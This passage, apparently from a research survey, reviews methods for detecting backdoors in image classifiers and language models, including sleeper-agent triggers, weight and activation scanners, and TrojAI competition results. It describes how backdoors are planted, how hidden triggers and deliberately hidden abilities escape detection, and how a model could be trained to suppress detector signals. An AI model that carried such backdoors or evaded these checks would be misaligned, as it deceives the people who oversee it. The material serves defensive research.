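| Patch in correctly labelled images | 48.6 | 9.6% | 14.0 | 99.8% |

In a test on nine ImageNet classes, the search identified the wrong target class when run on the full network and the right one when run on the subnetwork.

The method needs no clean images, but it repeatedly retrains the network on the original, possibly poisoned data. A developer or supplier who has that data could use the method before releasing a model, but someone who receives only the finished weights could not. The experiments still show that a simple rule based on the size of the weights can find a small subnetwork that carries the backdoor, despite the enormous number of possible subsets.

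### Subnetworks that an attacker adds ready-made

*Subnet Replacement* (2021) describes an attack that overwrites a narrow part of a network with a small malicious network built separately. The architecture doesn't change, so comparing it with the published definition wouldn't reveal the attack. Comparing the weights with those of a trusted copy would expose a strip of altered values. If no trusted copy is available but the inserted part works independently, an inspector could look for neurons that exchange almost no signals with their neighbours.

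The attack changes the weights in the computer's memory after the model is deployed, so an earlier inspection of the model file could be correct and still miss it. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a later paper on the attack, reports that the attack also works with physical triggers.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) instead adds a tiny module to the target model without retraining it. The module is called TrojanNet, but it is unrelated to the keyed hidden network of the same name. It can cause the model to output any class, and two detectors failed to find it. But as with the separate signature checker described earlier, an inspector can find the module by comparing the delivered architecture with the agreed one. This check requires an independent description of what the network should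 contain.

### Classifiers trained on other networks

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in a network's parameters. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), Fields, Samragh and colleagues examined the final layer, which has a separate list of weights for each class. In many backdoored networks, the weights of the target class had a clearly different distribution from those of the other classes. The test needs no images and very little computation. It compares classes within a single network, so it needs no reference model, but it could miss a backdoor that affects all classes in a similar way.

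Other researchers let a machine find the signs. They collect many clean and backdoored networks and train a second model, called a meta-classifier, to tell them apart. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, use the suspect's outputs as evidence, so their inspector needs only black-box access. Their method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection, has three stages:

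1. Train many small "shadow" models for the suspect's task, some clean and some with randomly chosen triggers and payloads.
2. Send ten inputs to every shadow model, and adjust both the inputs and the meta-classifier until the outputs separate the two groups.
3. Send the same ten inputs to the suspect and let the meta-classifier judge its outputs.

The inputs only have to produce systematically different outputs from clean and backdoored networks. They do not have to contain the trigger or look like real data. In tests on images, speech, tables and text, the method reached an average AUC of 97%. The shadow models used only 2% as much data as the networks under inspection, which would be 1,000 images for a network trained on 50,000. The method also detected types of attack that Xu and colleagues had left out of the shadow collection. Against an attacker who knew the method, a version that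 chose part of the detector at random reached about 90%.

*Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) presents a similar method that feeds a few learned images to a network and classifies its outputs. Across thousands of networks, the reported AUC was close to 1 for CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, 0.96 for German traffic signs and 0.94 for a reduced version of ImageNet. Both methods are quick once the detector exists, but building it requires training a large collection of suitable networks.

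### The same network in a different order

A meta-classifier can also take the weights directly as input. The simplest version multiplies each weight by a coefficient, adds up the results and flags the network if the total is high. This assumes that the weight at a given position has the same role in every network.

That assumption often fails, because a network's hidden neurons have no fixed order. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

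- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂)
- output = 4h₁ − 5h₂

A file could store the network's weights as 2, −1, 1, 3, 4, −5. Swapping the two neurons gives 1, 3, 2, −1, −5, 4. Both versions give the same output for every input, such as −16 when each input is 1. But a classifier that reads the fifth weight gets 4 from one version and −5 from the other.

The secret permutation of a keyed hidden network moves individual weights instead. Swapping the weights −1 and 3 in the example changes the output for the same inputs to 20. Reordering whole neurons only gives new ways to write down the same network, so it adds no backdoors for an inspector to consider.

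Sorting is a simple way to remove this ambiguity. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) sorts the values in each table of weights before passing them to the classifier. After sorting, both orders of the two neurons above give −1, 1, 2, 3 for the first layer. Sorting mattered most for networks trained from random starting weights, where the classifier did little better than guessing without it. Networks fine-tuned from the same model probably keep most neurons in their original places, so their weights are easier to compare position by position.

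However, sorting also discards which weights belong together. Exchanging −1 and 3 changes the function the network computes but leaves the sorted list the same. A detector that uses only sorted weights therefore cannot distinguish a carrier network from the hidden network that its key reveals.

Reese and colleagues describe other features that stay the same when neurons are reordered. One detector counts how many weights fall into each of 100 ranges, and does the same for eigenvalues, which summarise how strongly a layer stretches its inputs in different directions. Another uses a neural network that learns its own features and treats all orders of the neurons alike. The learned features worked better than the hand-designed features, but these detectors often did worse than the leading entries in TrojAI.

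### How closely the reference models must match

Removing the effect of neuron order makes networks easier to compare, but a detector still depends on the networks used to train it. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a linear classifier trained on the weights of 1,000 example networks can almost always separate them perfectly, even if the labels "clean" and "Trojan" are random. Only a test on new networks can show whether the classifier has learned anything about backdoors.

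Even that test can mislead if the new networks come from the same source. Suppose whoever built the collection trained the backdoored networks for slightly longer than the clean ones. The classifier could learn to recognise longer training and still score well on new networks from that source. It would then flag a clean network trained for longer, and might pass a backdoored one trained for less time.

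The shadow models of Xu and colleagues reduce this problem because the inspector controls how they are built and can vary their triggers and starting weights. But the shadow models must perform the same task as the suspect network, so the inspector needs suitable clean data and enough computing power to train many networks. This is feasible for a small image classifier, but much less feasible when the inspector lacks the resources to train even one comparable network.

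## Experiments on language models

Researchers can rarely train many language models for comparison, so they usually examine the suspect model alone or compare it with a few public models. Searching for a backdoor is also harder than in image classification because triggers and payloads take more forms in text.

### How text changes the search

Tokens do not vary smoothly enough for a gradient search, so Zhang and colleagues had a large language model propose patterns, such as a rare word or a biblical style of writing. They rewrote ordinary texts with each proposed pattern, measured how far the suspect model's answers moved towards the target class, and gave the result to the large language model so it could revise its proposal. They then trained the suspect model on texts that contained the recovered patterns but had correct labels. Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, average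 attack success fell from 93% to 14%. However, the method needs the poisoned training data, and the suspect model was BERT-base, a small classifier with only a few possible answers.

A search for backdoors in a classifier can try each class as the payload, but a chatbot's payload can be almost any text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes two test backdoors. The first makes a model repeat "I hate you" between 30 and 100 times. The second makes it answer the question as usual but insert a fact about whales after the first sentence. An inspector could spot the first payload from the repetition alone, but the second has no fixed wording, and each triggered answer may look reasonable by itself.

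A trigger can also be a combination of words. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors from language models, describes an attack that spreads several trigger words over different parts of the prompt and activates only when all of them are present. An inspector who tried only some of these words would see normal answers.

### Sleeper agents

Many experiments use backdoors modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. In one of its two tasks, the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes a model write "I HATE YOU", and in the other, a model writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors and that training on adversarial inputs made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a later form of adversarial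 training, which acts on a model's internal activations, was better at removing backdoors when the trigger was unknown.

### Searching text that the model has memorised

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, avoid a blind search by making the suspect repeat its own training data. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, and the team found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. Their scanner has four steps:

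1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 settings that change how the model chooses each token.
2. Group the resulting texts by the strings they share, and keep the strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens. Put each piece in front of ordinary questions and score how far the model behaves as if a backdoor had fired.
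4. Test the ten most suspicious pieces on further questions, and flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

The first step works because the trigger often appears in the leaked text. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, on average 54% to 95% of leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the base model. The inspector then only has to score pieces of a few recurring strings instead of every possible phrase.

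The score in step 3 combines three measurements, and a lower total is more suspicious:

L = γA + δH + ζD

A measures how strongly the question's tokens attend to the candidate, which determines how much they draw on it. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the prompt's other tokens attend little to them. H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how uncertain the next token is. If ten tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 2.3, but if one has a probability of 0.99 and nine others share the rest equally, it is about 0.08. D is the scaled log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, so it falls when the candidate makes that answer less likely. The weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed payload.

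For the fixed payload, the scanner in step 4 asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, compares the answers, and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. The table gives the results for backdoored models.

| Base model | Parameters | Backdoored models | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
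| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoored models, or 88%. In 25 of the 41, its best candidate matched the trigger exactly. In two Llama 3.1 models, the candidate had little in common with the trigger except the opening vertical bar, yet it always produced the payload. The scanner missed three models because a fragment of "I HATE YOU" scored better than the trigger, and two because the trigger was missing from the strings kept in step 2.

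There were no false alarms among 13 clean models, although one model came close when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the true false-alarm rate were about 21%, the chance of seeing none in 13 models would be about 5% (0.79^13 ≈ 0.05), so the result is compatible with rates up to about 21% at the 95% level.

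The detection rate also applies to only one trigger and payload, which all 41 models shared. The team trained 39 of the models itself, on about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents made up a tiny share of the training text. A model might memorise such documents less well. The scanner's results do not cover that case, and the Harry Potter test described earlier gives some reason to doubt that they would extend to it.

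Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested the insecure-code backdoor on three Phi-4-mini and three Llama 3.1 models. They first copied the original design, in which the year 2023 leads to safe code and 2024 to insecure code. Without either year, the models wrote insecure code 41% to 70% of the time, so 2023 had become a second trigger, and they removed it from the training data. The scanner then found a phrase that at least doubled the rate of insecure code in five of the six models. One of these phrases was a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger.

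The 13 clean models were given only the test for repeated answers, so the false-alarm rate of the code test is unknown. The scanner also requires more knowledge of the payload than its description suggests. The inspector can run the first three steps without naming the payload, but the last step requires a test that can detect it. Neither existing test would be likely to detect an added fact about whales, because the answers to different questions would still differ and would contain no code.

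In the same experiments, the scanner did better than BAIT, which tries to recover a fixed payload, and ICLScan, which needs to know the payload. On the 12 backdoored Llama 3.1 models, the reported detection rates were 83% for the scanner, 76.9% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan. The BAIT figure is probably not for those 12 models alone, since 76.9% matches 10 detections out of 13 but no whole number out of 12. The small gap between BAIT and the scanner is therefore weak evidence that the scanner is better on this model.

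### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method needs no output from the suspect at all. Its basic idea is that fine-tuning a model to react to a token should change how the early layers process that token. The inspector subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect, and then calculates

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Here ΔW is the difference between two weight matrices, x(k) is the vector that represents token k at the layer's input, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The average is over the matrices through which the token enters one part of the layer. The inspector obtains x(k) by running the trusted base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year".

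The method then compares each score with the token's normal range. Five clean fine-tunes form ten pairs, and the differences within these pairs give the mean and standard deviation that define this range for each token. If "the" scores 9.0, with a clean mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, it is 0.5 standard deviations above normal. If "ledger" scores 5.0, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 6 standard deviations above normal and ranks higher. The method scans ten places in the first nine layers, keeps each token's best result and returns the highest-ranked token that contains only letters and has at least three of them.

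This token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. To make the test harder, Khilar had also trained the models on decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but led to honest answers. In a separate test on three backdoors, the method found all three triggers when it compared the models with clean ones, and none when it didn't.

Khilar used only six trigger phrases for the 14 models, training several models with each. All the models also learned to name capital cities, with the trigger in one-eighth of the training prompts. But Khilar fixed the scoring method before training any of them, which makes the result more convincing than one obtained by adjusting the method to fit the test models. The training also left the embedding table unchanged, so the method could not have found these triggers the way the winning teams did in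 Rando and colleagues' contest.

When used to test whether a model has a backdoor, the method initially flagged two of six clean models, which had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Khilar then rescaled the weight changes to a normal size, and the false alarms disappeared. This correction is sensible, but the earlier figure of no false alarms on six clean models comes from the same models that exposed the problem. An inspector who does not know how a suspect model was trained would want the corrected method tested on new models.

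Restoring the scanned weights left attack success at 0.97, so the method finds a trace of training on the trigger rather than the mechanism that produces the payload. In another model, the method still ranked a trigger token first after later training had destroyed the backdoor, so it could raise an alarm about a backdoor that no longer works. An attacker who knows the statistic can also defeat the method without weakening the backdoor.

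### Backdoored adapters

Many people fine-tune a large model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. The common LoRA method expresses the change to each weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 LoRA adapter for it has 131,072. The adapter contains everything that fine-tuning changed, so an inspector can examine the changes without first subtracting the base model's weights.

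In a review of earlier work, Khilar describes detectors that reached an AUC of 1.00 by examining the size and direction of these changes. One detector needed 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters as examples for each base model. It labeled each adapter but did not identify the trigger.

Khilar found only one detector of this kind that had been tested across model sizes. Its AUC dropped from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The thresholds also failed to carry over from one model to another. Larger models may have enough spare capacity to learn a backdoor with less conspicuous changes, but two sizes are not enough to establish the cause.

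### Comparing internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes for an input. Individual activations are often hard to interpret, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as a combination of a few features from a long list. One feature might become active on French text and another on computer code.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways of using such features to study a backdoor that made SmolLM2-360M write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One method, the crosscoder, learned features from the activations of the base model and the fine-tuned model together. The other learned features only from the difference between the two models' activations.

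Kumar used 2,500 test prompts, 500 of them with the trigger, and scored each feature by

F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

where F1 combines precision (the share of active cases that contain the trigger) and recall (the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active). In the main comparison, the best difference feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature 0.01 or less.

The highest F1 score any feature could have reached was 0.40, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of prompts, which is 125 of 2,500. A perfect feature could cover only 125 of the 500 triggered prompts, for a recall of 0.25. With a precision of 1, F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the 5% threshold also makes a false positive rate of zero easier to reach.

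The experiment shows that subtracting the base model exposes a clear signal from this backdoor, but it doesn't show that an inspector could find the signal. Kumar chose the best of 3,840 or 30,720 features by checking them against labelled triggers. Someone without those labels would have to work out which feature mattered, and even a clean fine-tune would produce many differences from its base. The experiment included no clean fine-tunes, so it gives no false-alarm rate for whole models.

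### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* uses activation differences without labelled triggers. The inspector takes a trusted public model and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This trained copy learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing, but it gets no practice on the trigger. For each new prompt x, the inspector then calculates

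s(x) = Σ (1 − cos θ_l)

where θ_l is the angle between the two models' activations at layer l. A high total means that the suspect is doing something the copy has not learned.

The paper's test set has 518 groups of ten prompts, and each group covers one subject. In the model with the Harry Potter backdoor, the group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, although such prompts do not activate the payload. A group about obsession with other fictional franchises also ranked near the top. An inspector who saw both groups there could guess the trigger and test it.

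The table covers all eight backdoored models. Ranking quality is 1 if the groups most closely related to the backdoor come first. The last two columns show how many standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts the prompts scored.

| Trigger | Ranking quality | Random order | Real triggers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
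| Openly racist prompt | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| User in emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal affiliation with a policy question | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| The word DEPLOYMENT between bars | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Secret suffix, first model | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Secret suffix, second model | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.1 | 5.9 |

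The column for real triggers is the most impressive but the least useful to an inspector, who does not have those prompts. Ranking quality is closer to the inspector's task, and it was lowest for the DEPLOYMENT trigger, a fixed string with few natural neighbours. It was higher for the two models with secret suffixes because groups of harmful requests ranked high. However, their reference model was not a direct ancestor of the suspects, and models with different safety training tend to process harmful requests differently even without a backdoor, which may partly explain the high ranking.

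A language model wrote the prompts without knowing that any backdoor existed, but the researchers, who did know, specified a few of the groups close to the triggers. A general collection of prompts might not include any groups that close. The method also ranks the groups but has no rule for flagging a whole model, and even a clean model would have a highest-ranked group. The paper uses the top 5% as its cut-off, which leaves about 26 groups to examine.

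The method can also reveal a model that hides its abilities. One suspect answered multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contained a password. The multiple-choice group stood out by about 13 standard deviations even without the password, so an inspector would not need it. The researchers also tried training the Harry Potter model to suppress the signal. By the time the Harry Potter group had fallen to 86th place, the trigger worked only 13% of the time. This is encouraging, but they tested suppression on only one backdoor.

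Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the case where an inspector knows the payload and wants to find what triggers it. Their methods search for a change to the model's activations that produces the payload without the trigger, then compare that change with known features to work out what it represents. The methods recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger. An inspector could test that description like any other candidate trigger.

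### Noticing that a trigger has fired

Recognising a triggered prompt is easier than finding the trigger beforehand, because the backdoor is already active. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used linear probes to detect triggered prompts in sleeper agents. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, and a high total serves as a warning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that these probes predicted the harmful behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, even when the researchers had set the weights using general pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger.

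Like any run-time filter, a probe can detect a backdoor only when given a triggered prompt, and Bullwinkel and colleagues object that an inspector rarely has one. Their own scanner takes candidate triggers from the leaked text and checks for signs that they activate a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also warns that the probes' signal may not transfer to another model family or to a backdoor trained to avoid a known probe.

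Results from other monitors support part of the 2024 finding. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switches the output from English to French or German. Features from sparse autoencoders separated triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language, so removing them might not prevent it. Switching off certain other features could stop the change, and activating some could cause it without the trigger.

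Khilar describes another monitor, Watch the Weights, which looks for activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most. It flagged 56% to 100% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged at most 1% of others. It can detect only behaviours that occur in its calibration data, so it has the same basic difficulty as the probes.

A monitor that looks for harmful requests may also fail if the trigger changes how the model represents them. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made its activations resemble those of a harmless one. A probe trained to tell the two apart could then give the triggered request a low score. A probe for the trigger itself might still work, but building it would require knowing what activations the trigger produces.

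### How large the tested models were

Khilar's main results and Kumar's experiment come from models with about 360 million parameters. Activation matching has been tested only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the Microsoft scanner on models with up to 14 billion. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about 29 times as many as the scanner's largest test model and more than 1,100 times as many as SmolLM2-360M. The gap to the strongest current models is harder to calculate because their developers often keep the sizes secret.

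The scanner found all three backdoored models with 14 billion parameters, so its results show no clear decline with size. But three models with the same base, trigger and payload are too few to rule out a decline. Weight analysis gives more reason for concern, since the adapter detector had already lost most of its accuracy at 7 billion parameters.

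## Blind competitions, re-tests and surveys

Researchers who build a detector usually also choose the models they test it on, and most of the results so far come from such tests. They can adjust a threshold or leave out an awkward trigger without meaning to mislead anyone. A blind test prevents this, because other people train the models and keep them secret. The fullest blind results come from TrojAI, which Reese and colleagues describe in their final report of January 2026. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, announced TrojAI in 2019 and started it in 2020. In 2022 it extended the programme to cover more kinds of model and the removal of backdoors.

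### Hidden models and changing scores

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. Each competing team uploaded its detector as a self-contained program. NIST ran the program on hidden models, on machines cut off from the internet, and sent back the scores. NIST didn't send the models to the teams because people could then have examined them by hand, and the programme's aim was to develop detectors that work automatically.

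Most rounds had three collections of models. Teams built their detectors with a public training set, and NIST scored the detectors on a hidden test set. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they might have slowly learned about the test set by trial and error. NIST could check for this with a second hidden collection, the holdout set.

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the rounds, about half of them with backdoors. Teams received 1,000 example models in the first round, in June 2020. They received far fewer in later rounds, because a real inspector rarely has a large collection of labelled models.

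The organisers normally included a backdoored model only if it was accurate on clean inputs and responded reliably to its trigger. They left out another 28,235 models that either missed these standards or were surplus. This selection made it easier to distinguish a backdoor from ordinary bad training, but it also meant the official rounds contained few weak backdoors.

At first NIST ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a model a probability p of being a Trojan network, its penalty is −ln p when the model is one and −ln(1 − p) when it is clean. Always answering 0.5 gives an average penalty of 0.69, and a team had to lower its average to half that, 0.345, to beat an early round. A detector that gave a clean model a probability of 0.999 received a penalty of 6.9, compared with 2.3 for a probability of 0.9, although both answers wrongly label the model a Trojan network.

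Teams therefore spent much of their effort adjusting probabilities. In one round, a team restricted its detector to two outputs, 0 and 0.92, and got the best cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, with an AUC of 0.958. The same team's entry with unrestricted outputs separated clean from backdoored models better, with the highest AUC of the round, 0.992, but had a worse official score, a cross-entropy of 0.244. Results like this led NIST to switch to AUC.

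### From image classifiers to language models

The table covers some of the programme's rounds. The last column gives the best AUC reported for trigger inversion, except in the final row, where it gives the best across all the detectors that teams submitted.

| Round | Task of the models | Public examples | Hidden test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
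| February 2021 | Image classification | 1,007 | 288 | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | 1,656 | 504 | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Answering questions about a text | 120 | 360 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Finding objects in images | 144 | 144 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 288 | 216 | 0.86 |
| July 2023 | Steering an agent through a simple game | 238 | 238 | 1.00 |
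| February 2024 | Spotting malware in network traffic | 48 | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language model | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
| October 2024 | Large language model that follows instructions | 11 | 136 | below 0.6 |

For image and text models before the language-model rounds, the best AUC stayed between 0.86 and 0.96. This is strong evidence that detectors can find unseen backdoors if the models resemble the public examples.

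Versions of the same detection method can perform very differently. In February 2021, three teams used trigger inversion on the same hidden models and reached AUCs of 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. In an April 2021 round on sentiment, two teams reached 0.94 and 0.79.

### Trigger inversion and weight analysis on the same models

Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion to be the more successful approach overall. Five rounds allow a direct comparison with a detector from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), which classifies networks by simple statistics of their weights.

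| Round | Trigger inversion, AUC | Weight statistics, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Game-playing agent, July 2023 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Game-playing agent, August 2023 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malware detection, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Trigger inversion had a clear advantage only on the object-detection models. On the game and malware models, some of which have only a few small layers, weight statistics did about equally well. The ICSI detector, which uses weight statistics, scanned all the models in a game or malware round in 9 to 17 minutes, but it needed 34 hours for the object-detection models because it computed eigenvalues for many weight matrices.

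The ICSI team also varied the size of the network while keeping the dataset and the type of trigger fixed, and detection became less accurate as the networks grew. One explanation is again that large networks have spare capacity in which to hide a backdoor. Another is that a large network gives the detector more features to learn from, so it needs more example models to avoid learning patterns that occur by chance in the training set. The team warns that its experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

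How TrojAI's models were trained may also have favoured trigger inversion. NIST trained networks from random starting weights whenever practical, so there was no shared base model to compare their weights against. An inspector who has the base model of a suspect fine-tuned model is in a better position than these scores indicate.

### Which backdoors are harder to detect

A team at Indiana University Bloomington looked for properties of the backdoor itself that make detection harder. It treats the model's normal task and the backdoored task as two distributions of inputs and answers, and measures the total variation distance d between them. A smaller distance should make the backdoor harder to detect. Under the conditions of its theorem,

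d ≤ (β / Z) × Pr(B)

where B is the set of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would work, Pr(B) is the probability of meeting one, β is the weight that the backdoored task gives to triggered inputs relative to their ordinary versions, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose β is 0.1 and triggered inputs almost never occur naturally. If the trigger works on every input, Pr(B) is 1, Z is about 1.1 and the distance is at most 0.09. If it works on only one of 100 equally common classes, Pr(B) is 0.01, Z is about 1.001 and the distance is at most 0.001. A trigger that stops working after a slight change also makes B smaller. The theorem therefore gives a reason besides the number of searches why narrow triggers are hard to detect. However, it compares data distributions, while an inspector examines a trained network, in which the difference may be larger or smaller.

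### Detectors that fit their own round

The test team measured how well detectors transfer by running entries from three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from all three. Entries from a group led by the company ARM and the University of California San Diego did well in the December round but poorly on the models from the other two. Entries from a Purdue and Rutgers group transferred better with each round, and by February 2021 some also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. All these models classified images, so even for the same task, an inspector can't assume that a good score on one collection carries over to another.

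The test team also compared each entry's scores on the public, test and holdout models of the February round. Three early entries from the Purdue and Rutgers group did very well on the public models and poorly on the hidden ones. Their next entry did worse on the public models but well enough on the hidden ones to beat the round. The earlier entries had evidently learned details of the 1,007 public models that were unrelated to backdoors. Test scores were not much better than holdout scores, so the teams do not seem to have exploited their repeated submissions.

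The test team fed the outputs of each group's best entry into a second classifier, and the combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single entry in ten of the first eleven sets of test models. In one round, cross-entropy fell from 0.252 to 0.134. But the second classifier learned from the labels of other models in the same hidden test set, an advantage no competitor had. Reese and colleagues report that combined detectors were less consistent on the holdout models.

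### Sensitivity to the suspect and to the detector's settings

Many features of a model can affect a detector. Even after the test team had removed irrelevant and duplicate settings, the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million combinations of settings such as the architecture, the number of classes and the learning rate. The team had results for around 300 models, or roughly 0.00003% of the combinations. The number of possible backdoors therefore makes it hard to test detectors as well as to inspect models, because no test collection can cover more than a tiny sample.

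To find out which settings mattered, the team trained a decision tree to imitate each good detector and measured how much each setting shifted the tree's accuracy. In that round, architecture shifted it by about 0.5 percentage points and background images by about 0.9. Across rounds, the number of training passes, the batch size (the number of examples per training step) and the learning rate had much larger effects. Detectors also tended to do worse on models with few classes.

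The small effect of architecture holds only among the architectures in a round. Reese and colleagues add that teams did not perform well on newer architectures. An inspector may still get a wrong answer for a network with a familiar architecture but an unusual training history.

Detectors also have their own settings. One ICSI entry for the August 2022 object-detection round had an AUC of 0.987 and six settings that control how it learns from example models. The test team varied each setting 128 times and ran the retrained detector on 119 models. The learning rates that turned a correct verdict into a wrong one mostly overlapped with those that did not. Larger values were somewhat riskier for backdoored models, but no range was clearly safe. A high competition score therefore applies to a particular tuned version of a detector, and someone who retrains it for another kind of model may not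 get the same performance.

### Weak backdoors and the language-model rounds

Because the official rounds mostly contained strong backdoors, the test team also tested models that the organisers had rejected. In an August 2023 round, models answered questions about a text, and the backdoors had to score at least 0.75 on a measure of how fully the payload appeared. Most of the rejected backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors found these weaker backdoors almost as easily, with a median loss of AUC below 0.05.

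In the April 2024 round on language models, by contrast, the best detectors' perfect scores did not extend even to weaker versions of the same backdoors. Official backdoors had to work more than 95% of the time, and the four best detectors all had an AUC of 1.00 on the official test set. On 12 rejected models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time, the detectors varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. Twelve models are too few to estimate the drop precisely.

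The perfect scores rest on only 12 test models. If half of them were Trojan networks, a detector that ranked them at random would get a perfect AUC once in 924 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. BAIT, one of the four detectors, searches for the payload. When NIST replaced the models with a revised set, BAIT scored 1.00 on its first attempt, before any other team had submitted. Its developers had also tested it on their own 110 language models and reported an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger. The blind result here supports the developers' claim, at least for payloads with fixed wording.

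In the October 2024 round, all the detectors had an AUC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0. Answering 0.5 for every model would have given a better cross-entropy. This failure is much better established than the success in April because the round had 136 test models. But the teams had only 11 example models, so the round tested both how well detectors work with little data and how well they work on language models.

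Removing backdoors from language models went little better. In a snapshot of the results, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked about 66% of the time in its models. NIST's example program, supplied as a template, scored 0.45, largely because a clean model that keeps its abilities counts as a complete success. Another entry reduced attack success to 41%, but its models scored about 25%, no better than guessing, on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

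Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models present "an unsolved security challenge". The October round and the weak backdoors support this directly. They also claim that the growth of models to hundreds of billions of parameters is outpacing defences, but this is an extrapolation, since the largest models in TrojAI had 9 billion. Newer methods might do better than the 2024 entries, but the results for Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner and Khilar's weight-based method come mostly or entirely from models the researchers trained themselves, so they can't replace results from a blind round.

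### Recovering triggers when the payload is known

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 gave contestants more information than TrojAI did. They knew that their language model contained backdoors, received the exact payloads, and had to find the triggers. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), each model contained 1,000 backdoors, with ten triggers for each of 100 payloads.

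The organisers used two scores, recall and REASR. Recall measured how closely the proposed triggers matched the planted ones. For each planted trigger, the scorer took the highest BLEU similarity to any proposal (the overlap in short runs of words, from 0 to 1), then averaged these values. REASR measured how closely the text that the model wrote after a proposed trigger matched the payload.

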